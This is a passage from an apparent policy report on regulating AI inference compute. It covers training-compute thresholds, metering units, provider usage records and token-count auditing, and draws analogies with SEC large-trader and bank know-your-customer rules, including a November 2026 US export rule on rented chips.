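| 1.0 | High end of the 2023 estimates | 10^28 | 10× | 100× |

Every row takes the model past the EU threshold and at least up to the American one, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact exchange rate. It depends on whether inference can still substitute for training compute at 10,000 times the usual amount. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* puts the limit at a few orders of magnitude in most cases, with diminishing returns outside that range. Ruiloba Portilla's curves also flatten, which is a reason to doubt that a 10^24 model could perform like a 10^27 one, as the post argues. Making up a single order of magnitude is much easier, because it takes between 10 and 100 times the inference, which many customers can pay for on a few problems. A threshold is therefore most likely to miss models within a factor of ten or so below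 it.

This estimate may be too low for some kinds of work. Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens, but models with less training are usually smaller and use fewer FLOP per token, so the exchange is probably more favourable in FLOP than the table shows. The data are also limited. Most of the benchmarks are in science and mathematics, and the training figures for most closed models are estimates.

More importantly, the analysis covers single runs and leaves out repeated sampling with a filter, which Ruiloba Portilla says needs further study. Wang and colleagues' teams of small models relied on that method, and the models' performance in AISI's cybersecurity exercises hadn't levelled off when their tokens ran out. A plateau on exam questions is therefore limited evidence about whether more inference compute would help a customer attack a cipher.

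### Three gaps in the rules

Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, divides the problem into three gaps. One of them, threshold decoupling, is Ord's argument that a developer can train a model below the threshold and reach frontier performance with inference. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. Inference doesn't account for all of R1's performance, because its developer had also trained it to reason at length. But such training takes relatively little compute. An earlier Epoch AI study, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that improvements made after the main training run typically raised performance on relevant benchmarks as much as multiplying the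 training compute by 5 to 30 would. Their one-time cost was less than 10 percent of the original run's, and often less than 0.1 percent. A developer could therefore report all of that compute and still stay under the threshold.

Evaluation staleness also affects models over the threshold. A developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities with a fixed inference budget, and customers later use it with a larger one, so an accurate test result can stop describing the system in use. Caparelli Piochi gives the example of a cybersecurity agent that scores below the danger level when tested in isolation at the standard budget. Its operator then gives it web search and a place to run code, and lets it use hundreds of model calls to list a target's weak points, try attacks and look up newly disclosed flaws.

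Outside auditors often can't see the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because companies hide it. Caparelli Piochi calls this reasoning opacity. *The Inference Gap* adds that even visible reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. This has little to do with thresholds, but it matters to anyone trying to judge a customer's purpose from the model's reasoning.

Inference is one of several ways an AI system can improve after training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from a better base model. Besides inference, these include better software around the model and access to special assets, such as classified data, that the developer didn't have when testing it. Software and inference often work together. For example, an agent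 that looks for security flaws needs tools to examine code and enough compute to try many attacks.

### What the EU counts as training

The EU's count of training compute covers some inference because it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. For synthetic training data that isn't public, this includes the compute used to generate data the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed all of them to find those ten.

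A billion tokens count as training compute if a company trains on them, but they don't count towards any threshold if the company sells them to a customer who is attacking a cipher.

When developers count a model's training compute, they can leave out safety tests and other evaluations, failed experiments whose results they discard, the training of auxiliary models that score answers, and the generation of synthetic data that is publicly available. They can also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a new model learns from an older model's outputs. If a company uses a 10^26 FLOP model to teach a smaller one, the smaller model's total includes its own training and the compute used to generate the parent's outputs, but not the 10^26 FLOP used to train the parent.

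This could become a large gap if a second scenario of Ord's comes about, in which a developer gives a model a lot of inference compute, trains a new model to reach the same answers without it, and repeats the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way from no knowledge of the game. Within 72 hours it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The final network played at a professional level even with its search switched off, so a capability that had once needed heavy inference was now part of the model.

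It isn't clear that this works for language models. Ruiloba Portilla found only circumstantial evidence, mainly that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year. If that continues, the lessons will add very little to the count.

The EU count would still include this compute if a developer generated the data privately, but counting it might make no practical difference while the model stayed inside the company. Ord reads the AI Act as requiring oversight only once a developer places a model on the EU market. Ansari cites a legal analysis in which the act also applies to systems used internally, with narrow exceptions, though nobody has worked out what that means in practice.

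### Repairs

Forethought's essay suggests keeping the main threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long inference. This would have caught DeepSeek-R1. But training for long reasoning is now so common that the extra condition would exclude few new models, and the rule would amount to a general threshold of 10^24. That is very low, given that a one-billion-parameter language model in the Commission's guidelines took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24.

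France and Germany, by contrast, wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without new legislation.

Testing at several inference budgets looks more promising, and the EU's code of practice already requires developers of the most advanced models to take inference compute into account. Goemans and colleagues describe developers as moving towards a standard based on what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than the most the model can do. This gives testers a budget to work with, but testing at large budgets is expensive. Spending $100,000 on each of 50 problems would cost $5 million per model. Testers would have to use smaller budgets and extrapolate, which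 Goemans and colleagues consider more feasible for inference than for other gains because its returns follow fairly regular patterns. A plateau or a sudden step would make the forecast wrong, and a test at release can't anticipate software that outsiders write later, so developers would need to repeat the tests.

Caparelli Piochi would also make developers declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for a single call. This limit is easy to verify from logs but too narrow, because a customer who reaches it can make more calls, and many of the largest gains come from repeated attempts and teams of agents. The declaration would need to cover the total that one customer can use, which requires the provider to know which accounts belong to the same customer.

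The EU already has a form of capability trigger. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Ord notes that the Californian law does not allow designation below its compute threshold. A capability trigger is based directly on what regulators care about, but they can't apply it until there is a model to test. It also has to specify an inference budget, because a model may fail a test at $10 an attempt and pass at $1,000.

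The Commission doesn't seem to be in a hurry to develop this tool. In February, an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and put work on the systemic-risk criteria further down, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

Another option is to regulate companies, using a trigger such as revenue or research spending. California partly does this with its $500 million revenue test, but only for companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. A company-level rule could cover models that a developer uses only internally, and Goemans and colleagues suggest it could require an extra review whenever a company deploys a model with extended reasoning. They also warn that such a rule may favour established companies, turn into box-ticking and do little about open-weight models.

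For inference, it also applies to the wrong party. Someone who spends $100,000 on tokens may have no revenue, and the company selling them may have complied with every rule on model development.

### What a training threshold is still good for

Some researchers object that this changes little, because the base model still limits what inference and clever software can achieve. Many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can do dangerous things with them, even if frontier models still perform best.

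How well a training-compute threshold works depends on what it is for. The EU's category is meant for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission says this level will rise over time. Training compute is still a reasonable guide to which models belong in that category, since models with more training performed better at every budget in Ruiloba Portilla's data. It is a worse guide to which models can do a particular dangerous thing, such as finding a flaw in a widely used cipher. The difficulty of such a task is fixed, and over time more models below the threshold will be able to do it with enough inference.

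A training threshold also gives regulators early warning, which no measure of use can do. The Commission's guidelines give a simple estimate for large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A developer that plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens can calculate that it will take about 10^25 FLOP before buying any chip time. It then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and its estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 percent. But nobody can calculate in advance how much inference customers will buy or which of them will use it all on one problem.

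A regulator that measured inference could also use training compute to compare tokens from different models. By Ord's formula, a customer of a 10^25 FLOP model needs about 27 times as much inference as a customer of a 10^26 FLOP model to get the same result. Training compute weights usage only roughly, since good training methods can make up for a smaller run, but developers above the thresholds already have to estimate it.

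## What a cloud provider can measure

Compute has no agreed unit, so a rule about inference must first choose what to count, whereas a rule about cash can set its threshold in dollars. The practical candidates are tokens, FLOP, chip-hours, dollars and the length of a single run. Each measures something slightly different, and different companies hold the figures.

### Converting between units

FLOP is the obvious choice because AI law already uses it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes AI workloads as mostly long series of multiply-accumulates, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. A model performs roughly one of these per active parameter for each token, and the multiplication and addition count separately, which gives the rule of thumb of two FLOP.

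"Active" makes a large difference. Many current models are mixtures of experts, built from many sub-networks ("experts") of which only a few run for any one token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them per token. Its conversion is

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × 5.1 billion ≈ 10^10

100 million tokens ≈ 10^8 × 10^10 = 10^18 FLOP

The EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten million times higher. If a legislature extended it to cover use, the threshold would apply to customers of this model only after they had used a quadrillion tokens.

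Heim and colleagues also estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, if the chips average 34 percent of their top speed. That is about 130 million chip-hours, or about 7.7 × 10^17 operations per chip-hour. At that rate, one chip would process the 100 million tokens in a little over an hour. It would probably take longer in practice, because a chip generating text is idle much of the time while data arrives from memory.

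At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, $100,000 buys 50,000 chip-hours, or about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, close to the rough estimate for Anthropic's AES run. The same budget would produce nearly 4 trillion tokens from gpt-oss-120b but about 19 billion from a model with a trillion active parameters. A token limit would therefore be about 200 times stricter for customers of the small model, who get less capability per token.

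### How the units drift

| Unit | What it captures | Why its meaning changes | Who holds the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text a model reads and writes | A token from a better model is worth more | Model provider |
| FLOP | Calculation done | Newer models get more from each operation | Nobody directly, but both kinds of provider can estimate it |
| Chip-hours | Hardware occupied | New chips do more per hour | Compute provider |
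| Dollars | What the customer paid | Prices fall; discounts and subscriptions vary | Whoever sends the bill |
| Length of one run | Sustained work on one task | Faster models do more per hour | Usually the customer |

A fixed threshold in any of these units loosens over time. If a hard problem that costs $100,000 today became cheaper at the 73-fold yearly rate that Ruiloba Portilla found for benchmark scores, it would cost about $1,400 in a year, far below a threshold set to catch it today. Inflation has the opposite effect on the $10,000 cash threshold, which catches smaller purchases as prices rise. A FLOP threshold should loosen more slowly than a dollar threshold, because cheaper chips and thinner profit margins lower the price of a FLOP but not the number of FLOP a task needs.

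Run length is the closest measure of what worries people about a case like HAWK, which is sustained effort on a single problem, but it is also the hardest figure to get. The customer's own software usually runs the agent's loop and sends the model a separate request at every step, so the model provider receives thousands of requests and has to work out which belong together. The provider can do this in principle, because each request usually repeats the transcript so far, but compaction breaks the match. Run length also doesn't measure how many agents are working at once, so it is the same for a hundred agents working for 12 hours as for one.

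### A capacity unit in US export law

Since 19 November 2026, American law has measured rented compute in a unit other than these five, aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), significant means more than 12 million TPP. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

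TPP multiplies a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 rates at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A chip with twice the speed counts twice as much toward the threshold, so the threshold doesn't loosen as hardware improves, as one set in chip-hours would.

TPP measures how much computing a customer could run at once, regardless of how long it runs. At the speed Heim and colleagues assume, 760 H100s would need almost two years to perform 10^25 FLOP. But a customer who spent $100,000 renting chips at $2 an hour each to finish in 60 hours would need about 830 of them, which is above the limit. Spread over a month, the same purchase would take about 70 chips, far below the limit. A capacity limit therefore affects customers who do the work quickly but not those who spread it out, while a limit on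 total compute treats both the same.

Heim and colleagues recommend that compute providers estimate both how fast a customer uses compute and how much the customer uses in total. They worry that a customer could train a model in stages at several providers without reaching the threshold for total compute at any of them. The customer's rate of use could still reveal the training.

### What a model provider records

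Model providers have the most detailed usage records because they use them for billing. Ansari reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock and found that all four report token usage for each request. Anthropic's record has separate fields for input tokens, output tokens, "thinking" tokens, and tokens written to or read from a cache.

OpenAI bills a model's hidden reasoning, called thinking tokens, as output, according to the company documentation quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). Customers who can't read the reasoning still receive a count of its tokens, so a meter can include them.

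Cached tokens can badly distort a simple total. A cache stores the intermediate results from text the model has already read, so that a new request with the same opening needs much less calculation. Agents depend on this. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens to its transcript, and sends the whole transcript every time. It submits

1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 = 5.05 million tokens

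although the transcript ends up only 100,000 tokens long. Most of the 5.05 million will come from the cache and cost the provider little. A threshold on raw tokens would overstate this agent's compute many times over, and it would rank the agent far above a model that wrote a million tokens of new reasoning. Providers charge less for cached tokens and more for output, so their price lists already contain a rough set of weights.

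Providers also keep running totals for each customer. They cap how many requests and tokens an organisation can use per minute, and Anthropic's published limits go up to 10 million input tokens a minute, or about 14 billion a day. OpenAI moves customers to higher limits as their payments pass $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. Providers therefore routinely compare customers' totals with fixed thresholds, though they do it to manage capacity and fraud.

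Ansari rates six ways of monitoring inference as "deployable", "near-term" or "speculative". "Deployable" means only that a major provider already has the underlying technology in production. "Near-term" means two to three years of work, and "speculative" means that the idea exists only on paper. Ansari also asks how each method would hold up against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, the company deploying it, the end user, and someone who modifies it.

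| Mechanism | What it records | Readiness | Adequate against |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1: Usage and token accounting | Tokens per request | Deployable | 3 of 6 relevant adversaries |
| M2: Workload classification | Which experts inside the model run | Near-term | 0 of 8 |
| M3: Cache and reasoning-token accounting | Thinking and cached tokens, separately | Deployable | 3 of 8 |
| M4: Distributed-inference monitoring | Region that handled the request | Deployable | 2 of 6 |
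| M5: Account identity and request tracing | Which account sent the request | Deployable | 2 of 6 |
| M6: Power and cost monitoring | Energy and cost per request | Speculative | 0 of 6 |

M2, a log of which sub-networks ran in a mixture-of-experts model, is the most interesting of these. Different kinds of work tend to use different sub-networks, so the log might distinguish writing code from recalling facts without anyone reading the text. Every such model produces this information as it runs, but none of the companies makes it available. M4 is less informative than it sounds because it records the region where a request was admitted and routed, which may not be where the chips are.

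Providers keep the logs behind M5 for much less than the five years that banks must keep most of their records. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its own for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. Billing totals presumably last longer, so an investigator trying to reconstruct a customer's requests six months later might find only the totals.

The ratings involve some judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's full list, agreed on five and rated the other two more cautiously.

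### What a compute provider records

A company that rents out chips can measure how its machines are used, but by design it can't normally inspect the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues surveyed providers' privacy policies, interviewed six companies, and found that providers already hold customers' names, payment details and internet addresses alongside the rental records. Providers also track power use and network traffic across a cluster, and some record how busy each chip is.

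These records allow two estimates of compute. The simpler one needs only the bill:

FLOP ≈ chips × rated speed × hours × assumed share of top speed

The other estimate replaces the assumption with measurements, such as the chips' counts of operations, the data moving to and from their memory, or the power they draw. It is more accurate, but both estimates give only an upper limit for any one job, because the customer may have divided the chips among several. Customers can disguise some of the measurements by changing how their software runs, though this usually slows the software down. Heim and colleagues think it would be very hard or impossible for customers to alter the billing data.

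A provider might also infer what kind of work is under way. In one experiment, a classifier using data from individual machines distinguished AI jobs of ten different designs with 95 percent accuracy. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, in more controlled conditions than a commercial cloud, and nobody was trying to fool the classifier. Even without deception, a system that wrongly flagged 5 percent of 100,000 ordinary jobs would produce 5,000 false alarms.

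For inference, a cloud provider would want to distinguish a company serving a chatbot to thousands of people from a customer using the same number of chips on one problem. Network traffic might help, because a chatbot constantly exchanges data with the outside world and a team of agents working on a proof doesn't have to. But agents that search the web would be harder to tell apart from a chatbot this way, and the published classifiers make other distinctions.

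Power is a coarser signal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates power monitoring as deployable for whole facilities, while the later paper rates it as speculative for single requests. A data centre's electricity meter can show that a large cluster is running, but climate simulation and AI training can look alike on it, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate.

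Combining the records of model providers and compute providers would give a fuller picture than either has alone. A model provider can report that an account used 3 billion tokens on a particular model, while a compute provider can report that an account held 200 chips for ten days. Comparing these purchases would require converting both to FLOP, using the model's active parameters for the tokens and an assumed chip speed for the chips. Companies often keep the size of their best models secret, so a regulator would need them to disclose it or to report FLOP themselves.

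### Checking the count

A customer cannot independently confirm how many hidden reasoning tokens a model produced. Most research on this assumes that a provider would want to overstate the number to charge more. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways to overcharge. A provider can report a false number, or it can pad the reasoning with worthless text so that the high number is accurate.

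*CoIn* (2025) proposes a third-party audit in which the provider commits to a tree of digital fingerprints computed from the hidden tokens. The auditor uses the tree to check the number of tokens, then samples blocks of them to see whether they relate to the answer. The audit caught inflated counts up to 94.7 percent of the time. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that no audit resting on the provider's own evidence can verify the count, which has to be tied to attested hardware, cryptographic proofs or a third party that reruns the computation.

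When reporting to a regulator, a provider is more likely to be tempted to understate usage than to overstate it. It might want to spare a valued customer from scrutiny or avoid paperwork. Billing makes understating harder, because a company that charges for a billion tokens and reports 100 million has to keep two sets of figures, and an auditor can compare its reports with its invoices. This check doesn't work for flat-rate subscriptions, where the bill doesn't follow usage, or when a developer uses its own model internally, as in the HAWK attack, because there is no invoice.

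When a model provider rents its hardware, chip records offer another check on the token counts it reports. The FLOP implied by all those tokens can't exceed what the rented chips could have performed. If the implied FLOP is only a small part of that capacity, the company may have been training models, leaving chips idle, or underreporting its usage. The check applies only to the company's total, so it can't confirm the figure for one customer.

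Attested hardware could in time confirm individual counts. The model would run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. When it starts up, the hardware signs a statement identifying the code it has loaded. If that code includes the token counter, an outside verifier can check the statement against an approved version to confirm that the counter is the right one. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips support such environments, but none of the four companies offers them through its model service. Ansari rates the technique as near-term and attributes the delay to product decisions, since the technology exists. Attestation covers only what runs inside the environment, so it wouldn't cover any customers the provider served on other machines.

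Alternatives such as zero-knowledge proofs and certificates attached to each output are further off, and Ansari rates both as needing five to ten years of research. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a given model produced a given answer without revealing the model or the input, but producing one for a leading model takes orders of magnitude more computing than would be commercially viable.

Measuring computation on the chip itself would bypass the provider's software. H100s already contain counters for FLOP and memory traffic, but they were designed for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. One proposal would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of about 400 million, or half a percent of the transistors in an H100. Estimates in Ansari's hardware paper put development at 18 months to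 four years, with another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

### The large-trader rule as a model for metering

Stock markets have a similar measurement problem, because a trader can move prices by buying heavily through several brokers, none of whom knows the total. In 2011 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 13h-1 to deal with it. The rule covers anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million worth in a calendar month. Those thresholds were unchanged in December 2025, according to DFIN (2025), which sells compliance software.

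A trader who reaches either level files a form with the SEC and receives an identification number, which the trader then gives to every broker it uses. The brokers keep records of the trades made under that number and produce them when the SEC asks. They must also watch for customers who seem to be trading on that scale without having registered. The trader updates the form every year and can move to inactive status if its trading falls away. (The SEC later had the exchanges build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which collects order records continuously instead of on request.)

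The monthly limit catches traders who stay under the daily one. Someone who trades $12 million worth of shares a day is well below the daily limit, but over a month of about 21 trading days they trade about $252 million, which passes the monthly limit. For inference, a short window would catch a 60-hour burst, and a long one would catch a customer who spreads their use over time. Counting both shares and dollars has a similar advantage, since a trader in very cheap stocks reaches the share limit first and a trader in expensive ones reaches the dollar limit first. An inference rule could count both FLOP and dollars, so that heavy use of a cheap model or a flat-rate plan would still register.

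The rule also makes traders add up their own trading. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, the total covers every account a person controls "directly or indirectly", including through other people and any number of brokers. That suits AI use, where one company may buy tokens from three model providers and rent chips from a fourth, and only the company knows the total. The law also lets the SEC revise the trigger "from time to time", and a compute threshold would need revising far more often than a stock-market one.

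The comparison has two limits. First, a share of a given company is the same at every broker, but providers would have to agree on a conversion before they could add up usage of different models. Second, large traders have more reason to register, since they are mostly investment firms that have compliance departments and expect to keep trading. A customer attacking a cipher has good reason not to register, so providers would have to find that customer themselves, and each can count only the usage it sells.

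## Identifying customers and adding up their accounts

Suppose a model provider's records show 20 accounts that each spent $5,000 last week. They may belong to 20 small software firms, or to one person who is spending $100,000 on a single cipher. The meter gives the same readings either way. A threshold on use therefore needs a second record, which links each account to whoever is behind it, and then a sum:

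use by one customer = total use across every account the customer controls

Mistakes in linking accounts to customers make a customer's total usage look too low or too high. If the provider misses a link between accounts, one heavy user looks like several light ones. If it treats everyone behind an account as one customer, 10,000 students on a university's account look like one very heavy user.

### How banks link accounts to people

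A bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who its customer is. It checks the details a new customer gives against a document such as a passport, or against outside records such as a credit bureau's.

When the customer is a company, the bank may learn little from its name about who controls the money. Since May 2018 American banks have also had to identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or run it. The bank records everyone who owns at least 25 percent, plus one person with significant control, such as the chief executive. Stakes held through other companies count in proportion. Someone who owns half of a holding company that owns 40 percent of the customer has a 20 percent stake, so the bank needn't record them as an owner. Five partners with 20 percent each also fall below the threshold. Banks can usually take the customer's word about who the owners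 are unless they have reason to doubt it. The federal government had planned a register of owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting to it.

For a currency transaction report, the bank adds up the cash it knows one person moved in a business day, including cash that others moved on that person's behalf. If a customer deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, the total is $11,000 and the bank must report it. The bank totals deposits and withdrawals separately, so a $6,000 deposit and a $5,000 withdrawal don't trigger a report. If an employee deposits a shop's takings, the cash counts toward the shop's total. Two companies with the same owner normally count separately, but the bank combines them if it finds they aren't really independent, for instance because they share staff and pay each other's bills. AI regulators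 would need a similar rule for subsidiaries.

A bank can add up only the accounts a customer holds with it, because it doesn't know what the customer deposited elsewhere. This approach also works badly when the customer is another bank. Many foreign banks hold accounts at American banks to make dollar payments for their own clients, an arrangement called correspondent banking. The American bank must assess the foreign bank's controls, but it generally has no duty to check the foreign bank's clients and must rely on the foreign bank for most of what it knows about them.

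HSBC's US arm had no working knowledge of its Mexican affiliate's clients, even though the two banks shared a parent company. The US arm failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from the affiliate, and drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through it. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion to settle American charges.

### From banks to cloud companies

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) was the fullest early plan for applying customer checks to AI. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced chips. Egan and Heim wanted the government to set a threshold in total operations, which providers could calculate from the chip-hours on their bills. Providers would verify customers above the threshold, keep records on them and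 report any who matched a government list of high-risk profiles. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to cut a customer off.

They argued that renting gives a government more control than selling. An exporter can't take back a chip once it has left, but a cloud company can see how much a customer is using and stop the service at any time. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers partly because it would push those customers towards suppliers that the United States can't observe.

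Egan and Heim's threshold was meant to find developers of frontier models, and a footnote put inference outside their paper's scope. They recognized that adding up customers' accounts would be difficult. They wanted compute providers to work together so that customers couldn't evade the threshold, and asked the government to explain how competitors could share information without breaking antitrust law. The Patriot Act already gives American banks legal protection when they share suspicions of money laundering with each other.

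The Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify every foreign customer, however little that customer rented. *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* (Rapa and Evans, 2024) explains that a provider would first collect a name, address, email address, telephone number and source of payment, along with the internet addresses used to reach the account and the time of each access. The provider would then determine whether the customer and all beneficial owners were "U.S. persons". The rule defined a beneficial owner as banking rules do, with the same 25 percent test.

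If the customers and owners were all American, the checks ended there. Otherwise the provider had to verify the identity of the foreign ones from documents or other records, and have a written plan for refusing, restricting or closing accounts when verification failed. It had to keep the records for two years after an account closed or was last used. Breaking the rule could cost about $368,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and criminal penalties included up to 20 years in prison.

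These checks would have identified customers without measuring their usage. A provider would have had to report a foreign customer only if it knew of a transaction that could lead to the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks, and it would then have had 15 days to do so. Heavy use of a finished model wouldn't have triggered a report, and an American who rented chips to attack a cipher would have faced no identity verification beyond the first step.

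The department took comments until 29 April 2024 but had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the Biden order that the AI reporting was based on, although the customer checks came from an earlier order, which Trump had signed in January 2021.

### The November 2026 chip rule

By February 2026 the Trump administration had brought back customer checks by attaching know-your-customer conditions to export licences for individual deals, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Many of these conditions resembled ones in the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing that the administration had declined to enforce. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 made customer screening a condition of certain chip exports to China and required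 recipients to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is broader. Under it, a data centre can rent up to 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H100 chips) to companies from China, Macau and other embargoed places before its chips need a licence.

The rule covers a company if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in one of the listed places, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. BIS (2026) had already applied the same test to chip sales in guidance issued in May. This test is simpler than the banks' 25 percent test because it requires identifying only the ultimate parent, not every large shareholder. But Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a passage in the rule that also requires data centres and exporters to look into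 "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in those countries.

The adding up works differently from a bank's. Morrison Foerster describe a total for each data centre, or for several "linked" ones that share resources and balance work between them. On that reading, two unrelated Chinese companies that each rented 400 H100s in the same data centre would together take it past the limit, at about 12.6 million TPP. One Chinese company that rented 400 in each of two unlinked data centres, run by different operators, would take neither past it. The total measures how much computing power a data centre provides to a class of customers, so it can miss how much any one customer is using.

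The rule also applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, reselling or transferring its chips can require a licence, even if the current holder had no part in the original export. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January. Nvidia has told its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to Morales (2026), *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

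BIS presents the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, but the limit depends only on capacity. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* reports that the only exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show, and that systems that generate text, images, video or code do not qualify. A Chinese firm that rents 800 H100s to run agents on a hard problem therefore counts the same as one that trains a model on them. The limit applies to inference as well as training, though only for customers from certain countries.

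| Rule | Whose activity adds up | Over what | Test for hidden owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cash reports | The person who moves the cash, or for whom others move it | One bank, one business day | Company owners with 25 percent, plus one person in control |
| SEC large-trader rule | The trader | All brokers, by day and by month | Direct or indirect control of accounts |
| Commerce draft, January 2024 | No total | – | 25 percent, or substantial control |
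| Chip rule, November 2026 | All customers from listed countries | One data centre or linked centres, at any one time | Headquarters of the ultimate parent |

### What model providers check

Opening an account with a model provider usually takes an email address, a telephone number and a payment card. A card shows that someone can pay, but one person can hold several cards, and the one used may belong to an employer or a relative.

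In April 2025 OpenAI added a stronger check, which requires customers to verify an organisation before they can use some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. Verification takes a government-issued identity document from a country where OpenAI offers the service, and the company's help page says that one document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. An organisation is a kind of account that a single person can create, so the check ties the account to a person but doesn't establish who owns the business. The 90-day limit slows down anyone who collects accounts, but one person could still verify four a year, and OpenAI would have to add up the usage of all four to know that person's total.

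In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from its services if they are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from regions it doesn't serve, such as China. This test is much looser than the banks' 25 percent, but banks use theirs to decide which owners' names to record, while Anthropic uses its test to decide which customers to turn away. A company that is 40 percent Chinese-owned could become an Anthropic customer, whereas a bank would want to know who held the 40 percent.

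Some providers also ask customers to verify their identity to use particular capabilities. Models often refuse or block requests that look like hacking, which hinders professional security testers. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme meant to reduce this problem for legitimate security work. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for a whole team.

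Vetted access of this kind puts the heaviest checks where the provider expects harm and spares everyone else, but it depends on the provider recognising a sensitive request. An attack on a lattice-based signature scheme may consist largely of algebra and small experiments, and a customer who kept to the algebra might never trigger the check. The amount a customer uses could also trigger verification, since it doesn't depend on what the work looks like.

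### Microsoft's call for mandatory screening

These checks are voluntary and each company chooses its own, but Microsoft wants a law. It was already proposing customer checks for AI in 2023, when Egan and Heim cited it. On 8 December 2026 its president, Brad Smith, renewed the campaign in *AI safety can't wait* (2026), warning that technology is moving faster than society's ability to protect the public. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) reports that a 65-page white paper accompanied the post and Smith wants Congress to pass a bipartisan law in the first half of 2027. The law would also let the government halt or delay the release of a dangerous model.

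The screening would apply to customers who develop AI software on a cloud company's infrastructure, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Cloud companies would have to report potentially questionable behaviour to the government. Smith presents this as extra protection against misuse of open-weight models, which often run on rented chips but have no model provider monitoring their use.

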